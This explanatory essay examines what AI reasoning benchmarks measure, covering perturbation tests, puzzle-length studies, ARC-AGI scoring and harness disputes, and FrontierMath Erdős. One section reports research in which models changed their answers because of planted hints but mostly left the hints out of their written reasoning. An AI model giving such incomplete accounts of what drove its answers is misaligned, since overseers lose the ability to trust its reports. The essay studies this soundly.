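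Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They note that some AI systems can already do things people can't, such as perceiving their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance using laser light. They also say that researchers have yet to show how the ten faculties relate to performance on real-world tasks.

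## Do high scores on reasoning tests show deliberate reasoning?

A model that answers a problem correctly may have worked the answer out, remembered it, or used a shortcut that would fail on the next problem, and it gets the same score in each case. To tell these cases apart, researchers change details that shouldn't matter, make a puzzle harder in small steps, ask the model for the rule behind its answer, or plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. All four methods have found models doing something other than what their scores suggested, but most of the famous examples involve outdated models.

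### Changing the details

A perturbation test changes a problem in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who knows how to solve it, then checks whether the score falls. The best known is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that keep the solution steps but vary the names and numbers, so a problem about a baker might become one about a florist with 6 trays of 15 plants. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models.

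Scores usually dropped a little, and more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. They also varied between versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that got roughly 80% right, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 problems than on its worst. Luck alone could produce a gap that large, so it need not be a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets will then differ by about 18 points on average.

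Adding a single irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, a drop much too large to be due to chance. In one altered problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and the text mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, but some models subtracted five.

The answer format may explain some of the smaller drops. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats the test on 20 of the open models with reworded instructions, partly because strict formatting requirements can hurt some models' performance. The scoring program looks for a number after the words "The final answer is" and otherwise takes the last number in the response. If a model wrote "She fills 6 bags, each holding 3 rolls", the program would record its answer as 3.

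It also isn't obvious that people would do much better, and Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any. Children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on OpenAI's unaltered school problems, compared with 55% for an early model, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Around 1980, maths educators in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the two numbers. Few people would conclude that these children couldn't reason. They had probably learned in maths lessons to use every number they were given, and a model trained on school problems could easily pick up the same habit.

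Newer models mostly no longer have this weakness. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026) uses the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models' performance largely held up when problems were paraphrased or reformatted.

Results on harder problems are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026) applies 13 changes to problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about half for two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B. All the models handled substituted words fairly well. The open models had the most trouble with distorted syntax and visual encodings of the text, and some of them dropped to 0%.

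Those last changes test reading as much as mathematics, so a model may score 0% because it couldn't decipher the problem rather than because it couldn't solve it. Claude's result looks more like a quirk of that model, or of how the testers ran it, than a limit on language models in general, since the scores of two other leading models hardly fell.

Averages can also hide failures on single problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a competition problem that GPT-5.2 solved every time in its original wording but 60% of the time after a rephrasing. This example was chosen to show that such failures exist, so it doesn't tell us how common they are. Still, the best models no longer fail school problems because of an irrelevant sentence, but they sometimes fail harder ones after a harmless change of wording.

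### Making a puzzle longer

Mirzadeh and several of the same colleagues at Apple later changed the size of the problem instead. *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) tests models on puzzles that a tester can make harder without changing the rules. One is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player moves the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

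On easy puzzles, ordinary language models often did better, with less computation, than reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve. The Apple researchers interpreted these results as a breakdown of reasoning.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test confuses reasoning with typing out moves. Its preliminary experiment instead asked models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all reached very high accuracy on 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the method, but not much more, because the program is a standard textbook exercise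 that a model could produce from memory.

The Apple researchers answered that the models made errors long before they reached their output limits. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so. This is a good reply to the complaint about output limits, but it doesn't establish that the models couldn't plan.

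Suppose a model knows the method but has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong. It will finish seven disks without a mistake 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁷), eight disks 8% of the time, and ten disks about once in 29,000 attempts. On ten disks, its first mistake will come at around move 100 on average. This is very close to the collapse that Apple reported, even though the model's reasoning gets no worse as the stack grows. A constant error rate doesn't explain the shorter answers on the hardest puzzles, which suggest that something else changed.

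*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended thinking. It made 22 correct moves, put a large disk on a smaller one, and continued with illegal moves until move 63, where its answer ended with the claim that all the disks were on the last peg. The puzzle takes at least 127 moves. A person might well lose track after 22 moves, but someone checking their work would probably notice that they had finished in about half the minimum.

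River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, had a more basic fault: the researchers marked models as failing versions that were impossible to solve. Actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat in the larger versions held three people, which is too few for six or more pairs to cross under this rule. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

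The comment's most useful point is that counting moves doesn't measure a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule. The shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks takes far fewer moves, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Someone repeating the Apple study with current models would need to vary solution length and difficulty separately. The figure of eight disks applies to 2025 models and is weak evidence about later ones.

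### Asking for the rule

A correct answer can also rest on the wrong idea. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of 480 small grid puzzles similar to the ARC-AGI tests but simpler. Each puzzle involves one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, and has to make the same change to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked solvers to state the rule in words, then judged whether it was correct and whether it expressed the intended concept.

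In an invented example, the top object disappears in every demonstration, and its colour always has the lowest code number. "Remove the top object" and "remove the lowest-numbered colour" both fit. If the same coincidence holds in the new grid, both rules give the right answer, and a tester who marks only the answer grid can't tell which rule the solver had in mind.

When the puzzles were presented as text, the best model, o3, matched or exceeded people's accuracy, but its rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than theirs. It relied more on shortcuts like the colour codes. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but a substantial share of their rules were still right, because they had often identified the concept but failed to draw the grid. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated it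 for images.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. A rule that fits every demonstration isn't exactly a mistake, since nothing in the puzzle excludes it and the model may have had no reason to prefer the designer's rule. The model may also have used a different rule from the one it states. A stricter test would add a grid on which the designer's rule and the alternative give different answers. If a model removed the lowest-numbered colour there as well, it would be hard to argue that it had understood "top".

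### Does the written reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second worry in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or an answer hidden in the data attached to the question. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned this influence.

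Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. The length of the reasoning is therefore not evidence of careful thought, since a model could write a page of plausible argument for A when it had chosen A because of the professor's opinion.

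People also give incomplete accounts of their own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, then said they had chosen it for its quality. Such an account is weak evidence of how someone reasoned, but its incompleteness doesn't prove that no reasoning took place.

The result also depends on how simple the hint is. A model can copy a hinted answer such as "A" without writing anything down. METR ran a similar test in August 2025 with hints that took some work to decode, and found that models which used such a hint nearly always decoded it in their written reasoning. This makes sense if models use the text to store intermediate results they need, since a simple hint doesn't require any. Written reasoning is probably a better guide to long calculations than to motives or biases.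 The 25% and 39% figures are for two models from early 2025, and current models would need new measurements.

### Invented languages

The tests so far look for failures. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (September 2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues looked instead for successes that shallow pattern matching couldn't explain. "Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for a system that only recombines patterns in the words it has seen. The researchers described made-up languages to several models without giving examples. To follow the description, a model had to write text that would be extremely improbable in any normal document.

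The experiments covered GPT-4o, OLMo 2, an untuned version of Llama 3, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, with 50 answers collected per model for each task. One task measured the use of letter pairs that are rare in English. When GPT-4o wrote an ordinary story, the typical share of rare pairs was 0%. When the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English, the share was 0.2%. When the prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, it rose to 57%. A model that only echoed its prompt would have used the pairs whenever they were listed. Llama 3 showed no reliable difference between the two prompts that listed them.

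The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one, the ending -qw marks the past in the first system and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending changes the meaning. Another version had about 17 rules, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. A score of 1 meant that an answer had the same mix of short character sequences as the key. Qwen3 with thinking scored a median of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched the key exactly. The researchers had searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their materials and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

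Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models must form some abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. They avoid calling this reasoning, and they don't claim that it happens reliably. That limited conclusion seems right, since it is difficult to see how word statistics alone would make a model reverse the meaning of -qw on request.

Zimmerman and colleagues also argue from these results that some reasoning benchmarks probably don't require the abilities they are meant to measure, since OLMo 2 scores 87.6% on GSM8K but showed no detectable rule-following on the hardest translation. This is less convincing than the first conclusion. The hardest language also requires using numbers and punctuation in unfamiliar ways, and the study found signs that models did worse when the output was split into more tokens. OLMo 2 may have worked out the rules but been unable to write the answer,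 much as the models in Beger and colleagues' study sometimes identified the concept but couldn't draw the grid. All the models are also well behind those of late 2026.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Solving a problem with no known answer is stronger evidence of reasoning, because the model can't have memorized the solution. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, first built its FrontierMath benchmark from expert-level problems with known answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 57% of those problems had been solved by at least one model by October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch had published an article titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks".

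In September 2026 it released a much harder set, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The set contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones, taking only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

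AI systems had already solved some open problems, but mostly inside companies that didn't disclose how many others they had tried. The mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave every model one attempt at every problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had mathematical software and an offline library of papers up to 2022, but no internet access. They had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean version of a problem matches the original (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Bloom reviewed the statements that hadn't come from an existing collection.

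A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős first considered in 1931, but this didn't count towards its score because it cost $405. The conjecture is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős thought that the largest member could not be smaller than this by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that for any ε > 0, however small, some such set of n numbers has a largest member of at most ε × 2ⁿ.

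Epoch then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra and larger budgets. These brought the total to 5 of the 68 problems and cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. All 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems failed. Some of those failures may reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recounts that when an OpenAI model disproved an earlier Erdős conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

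The count had risen from 5 to 17 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that lists solutions from any source. Many of the new ones came from OpenAI's release of 6 October. The release contained 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Disclosing the number of problems attempted is a big improvement on announcing only successes, but the release isn't a controlled test. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the computing time for individual problems. It also quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat the claim that a single agent solved them in one go as unverified until others can repeat it with the model. Three manuscripts without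 Lean proofs have since disappeared from the collection, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

A proof that Lean has accepted is valid however the model found it, but how the model found it affects what we can conclude about the model. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions in existing papers. Epoch's set guards against this because nobody had published a solution to any of its 68 problems when the models were trained.

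In mathematics, at least, current models can produce new arguments in which a long series of steps has to be right, which neither recall nor lucky guessing explains. Astra solved one problem in all four attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which doesn't look like retrieving a stored solution. They add that the proofs may still combine known techniques, and that experts will need some time to judge how new the ideas are.

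It is less clear what high scores show about other kinds of reasoning. The benchmark tests whether a model can answer questions but not whether it can find ones worth asking, which many mathematicians consider harder. Its problems come mainly from fields that Erdős and Bloom like, such as combinatorics and number theory. The best model at mathematics is not always the best at other tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its combined index of maths benchmarks, with a score of 170, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, where Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Most subjects also have no tool like Lean that lets a model or its user check an argument for errors.

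### Reliable answers and deliberate processes

Disputes about these results often mix two questions, whether a model's output is reliable and whether the process behind it counts as deliberate. These questions are separate, since a calculator is reliable without deliberating, and a jury can deliberate for a week and still convict the wrong person.

We measure reliability by counting errors under the conditions people care about. Astra failed to solve 66 of the 68 problems within the budget, but it misled nobody, because Lean accepted no false proofs. Without such a checker, people have to find the errors themselves. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research problems right in First Proof, a June 2026 test. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, and the organizers needed thirty expert referees to sort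 the good from the bad among 39 submissions. A patient who asks a model about a symptom has no expert referees to check the answer, so an answer that changes when the question is rephrased is a problem whatever we call the process that produced it.

The dispute about the process is harder to settle, partly because the two sides rarely say what would count as evidence. Evans and Stanovich's definition of deliberate thinking requires working memory, which suggests an experiment. Psychologists overloaded people's working memory; a tester can similarly delete or alter a model's intermediate notes and see whether the answer changes in the way the alteration implies. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on the notes. METR's results with hard hints suggest that models do use their notes in long calculations, while Chen and colleagues' results with easy hints show that the notes can leave out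 what decided the answer. Both can be true of the same model on different questions.

On this definition, it seems fair to call a model's work deliberate when it spends 15 hours on a proof, trying approaches and building on partial results, but not when it produces a page of argument written to fit a professor's opinion. Describing a whole model as deliberate or not deliberate ignores this difference.

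How a model reaches its answers matters even to someone who only wants good answers, because it affects whether the model will get later puzzles right. A model that solved a puzzle with the rule "remove the top object" will probably solve the next one too, whatever the colours, while a model that used the colour codes will be right only when they happen to give the same answer as the rule.

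## What have the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar problems measured?

ConceptARC, the set of grid puzzles where o3 relied on colour codes, is a simpler relative of the ARC-AGI tests. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019, with a definition of intelligence that the puzzles were meant to embody. The series is probably the most thorough attempt to turn one vague capability into a score. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version. On the third version, the best score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months.

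### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system converts its priors (what it knows before it starts) and its experience (what it goes through while learning) into skill at new tasks. If two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in 3 hands and the other in 300, the faster learner seems more intelligent, unless she had already played a nearly identical game for years. A fair measure therefore has to account for priors, experience, and how different the new task is from anything familiar. Chollet also formalized the definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

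Chollet wanted to compare people with machines on puzzles that no test-taker had seen and that required only knowledge everyone shares. He took his account of this knowledge from developmental psychologists, who call it core knowledge. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. The puzzles contain no words and require no other facts about the world.

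*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. A benchmark designer needs only that second claim, while anyone who calls a high scorer "generally intelligent" has to assume that intelligence is nothing more than efficient learning.

### From grids to games

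A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule that Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives as an example is to remove everything except the largest structure. Here is an invented demonstration of that rule:

```
Before         After
0 0 0 0 3      0 0 0 0 0
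0 6 6 0 0      0 6 6 0 0
0 6 6 0 0      0 6 6 0 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
8 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0
```

People see the puzzles as coloured squares, with green for 3 and magenta for 6, while language models usually get the numbers. A second demonstration in which the largest object is green would show that the rule isn't "keep only the magenta squares". Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't memorize the rules in advance, and the few demonstrations provide little data for finding statistical patterns.

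The winning program in a 2020 public competition solved about 20% of the secret test puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the demonstrations. In the 2024 competition, the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which means adjusting a model on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the first version of the test had long been difficult for AI systems until late that year, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made the decisive advance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and the competitions.

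ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps or several rules at once. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve all of them. In December 2025 the best standard commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. Ten months later Gemini 4 Argon solved 91.3%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours, has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a square. Nobody explains the game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out what the keys do, then what the guards do, and then what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick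 reactions don't help.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | grid puzzles | harder grid puzzles | games without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 8 minutes a game, when solved |
| Early AI score | about 20% (competition, 2020) | 24% (competition, 2025) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
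| GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026. Models other than GPT-6.2 also score high on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, so the test's scores no longer distinguish the best models.

Accuracy leaves out much of Chollet's definition of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. The third version of ARC-AGI was the first to include efficiency in the score, though it counts moves, not money or computing time.

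### Scoring a game

Let h be the number of actions a typical successful human took to finish a level and a the number the AI took. The AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the score is (10/20)² = 25%. If the AI took 100, the score is 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because otherwise a player that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a two-action shortcut on one level from raising an AI's average too much.

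Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. An AI that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, and finishing those three faster would not raise its score. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when completing the level would earn only 4%. The AI in the 100-action example would therefore get zero.

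The rule heavily penalizes blind trial and error but doesn't penalize thinking. A model can consider a move for an hour, or simulate the game internally a thousand times, and the score still counts one action. This is a defensible way to measure how much a player learns from each thing it tries, but it doesn't measure efficiency in the ordinary sense. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models cost about $17,000, or $315 a game. Human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

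*ARC-AGI-3* describes its games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, though on many games six or more did. The h in the formula is the median among only the people who completed the level, so a person who gives up halfway through doesn't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in making the human bar look lower, but the estimate is plausible given how the baseline is calculated. A model with 40% would then be a little worse than the average tester, whereas most people would infer a much larger gap from "humans score 100%".

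### One model, two harnesses

At first ARC Prize refused to rank models that used special harnesses. Models got a short prompt beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and no tools. The foundation feared that with a harness full of hints, the test would measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. To demonstrate the danger, its staff built as much human knowledge of the games as they could into a harness, which scored 95.3% on the 25 public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

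A second experiment is harder to interpret. ARC Prize had researchers build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on all the others. One, from Duke University, let the model write Python programs to search and process its record of past moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. In BP35 it scored 0% both ways. Neither game was one of the original three, so the result shows that a harness's effect on unfamiliar games can be unpredictable. *ARC-AGI-3* presents it as clear evidence that success on games a harness-builder has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the Duke harness did carry over to TR87.

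ARC Prize also inferred from the 97.1% that models could perceive the games well enough and were failing for other reasons. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite position in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The Duke result can't settle this, because the harness may have supplied perception that the model lacked. A Python program can pick objects out of a grid that a model reading 4,096 numbers might miss.

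In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the plain official setup too. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which seemed odd for a model that could finish commercial video games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output. OpenAI argued that testers should use these settings because its own products do.

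When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it used two harnesses and published both results on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning and summarize long histories. On the same 55 games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

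TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with "none" (35.2%) than with "low" (17.5%). This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

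OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling, citing a score of 99.9%. In OpenAI's view, a test that keeps a model from retaining its own reasoning mostly measures the effect of that loss. ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal, minimal conditions, which the foundation still believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it.

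OpenAI has the stronger case about what Astra can do. The people in the testing centre could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so the harness that preserves reasoning is closer to the conditions under which humans set the baseline. Its features are also not specific to this benchmark, since ordinary users get similar ones. ARC Prize has the stronger case about comparing models, because when each model runs in its developer's own harness, a difference in scores may reflect the quality of the memory software as much as anything else. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large for two models from the same year.

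Harness developers have since claimed similar jumps for other models. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. Agno, another developer of agent software, reported that a small Gemini model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it was given GPT-5.6's notes on the games. These are the companies' own results. The Agno score also has a different meaning from the original one, because a model that starts with another model's notes is not new to the games, and its action count no longer measures how fast it learns.

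### Did the capability rise, or only the score?

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize think the rises reflect a real change in what AI systems can do. Their best evidence comes from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models vastly bigger with little effect on its scores, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026, which answer without a reasoning phase, still did poorly on it. Scores rose sharply when models began to reason before answering, and the same models soon became useful for programming. If ARC-AGI-1 had measured only familiarity with grid puzzles, it would be a strange coincidence for its scores to rise with the same change that made coding agents work.

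The ARC Prize Foundation is similarly impressed by Astra. Its president, Greg Kamradt, is quoted on OpenAI's launch page calling Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that the best models tend either to miss the point of a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI systems learned to finish the games. Astra also invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for moving a part of a mechanism, and used it to plan several moves ahead.

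Another explanation for the higher scores is that developers trained their models for the test's format. ARC Prize believes this happened, at least in part, with the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to write thousands of new grid puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the successful solutions. After enough rounds, the puzzles in the secret test resemble ones the model has practised on, even if it has never seen those exact puzzles. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours. The model must have been trained on ARC data, which is unsurprising because ARC Prize had published practice puzzles for years. This doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

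In September 2026 Cognizant described a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, which it had trained on ARC data alone for about four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant presents this as proof that strong reasoning doesn't need a huge model. The result shows at least as well that a system can score 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with no general ability, because this one can only do grid puzzles and does badly on harder ones. It doesn't follow that large models got their scores the same way.

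Several smaller models in ARC Prize's table show an even sharper drop between the second version and the third. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82%. If the first two scores measured skill at unfamiliar problems, these models would be expected to do much better on the third. Either their developers had trained them well for grids, or the games require something that the grids don't, such as keeping track of a long series of moves. Different harnesses might also account for part of the gap between these models and the leaders, since memory matters so much in the games.

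The format explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3 because its designers, having learned from the earlier versions, made the secret games deliberately different from the public ones and released only 25 public games for practice. It is still possible, though, because a developer could generate thousands of games with coloured squares and unexplained rules, and training a model on them would teach it what to try first in a new game. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the more general objection that the series may define intelligence so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle that it measures aptitude for that class.

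Chollet's own definition makes this objection more serious. It counts everything a system knew and practised beforehand, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions within a game. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people needed, which is impressive, but nobody adjusted for its prior experience. People also bring decades of experience, which for many includes a lot of time playing video games. ARC Prize tries to equalize priors by building games that need only core knowledge, but extra knowledge could still help.

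Other critics complain that each new version moves the target, which ARC Prize doesn't really deny. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for problems that current systems fail, early scores will be low, as they were with the successor to the language benchmark GLUE. A launch score of 0.5% then shows that the designers found a weakness, not that AI systems lack 99.5% of some general ability. The rise to 100% is also hard to interpret, because fixing that one weakness would be enough to produce it.

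Chollet has kept the same definition of intelligence since 2019, even though the tests have changed. Introducing a new test is reasonable, just as a doctor may order another test after the first comes back clear. ARC Prize also said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system was generally intelligent, and repeated this when Astra came close to one. It noted that the games are small, closed and predictable, unlike the outside world. The drawback is that new tests can find missing abilities but can never show that none are missing. When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it was still exploring what a successor should test, and mentioned open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, both of which are very different from learning a game on a grid.

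### What would settle it

Fairly cheap experiments would resolve some of the disagreement. A tester could renumber the colours, so that 3 meant magenta and 6 meant green, or present the same games as text descriptions or sounds. People might be slower at first but would still see the rule. Researchers have used perturbation tests like this on school maths problems. A large drop in a model's score would suggest that it had learned the format, provided the tester had first checked that the model could read the new one.

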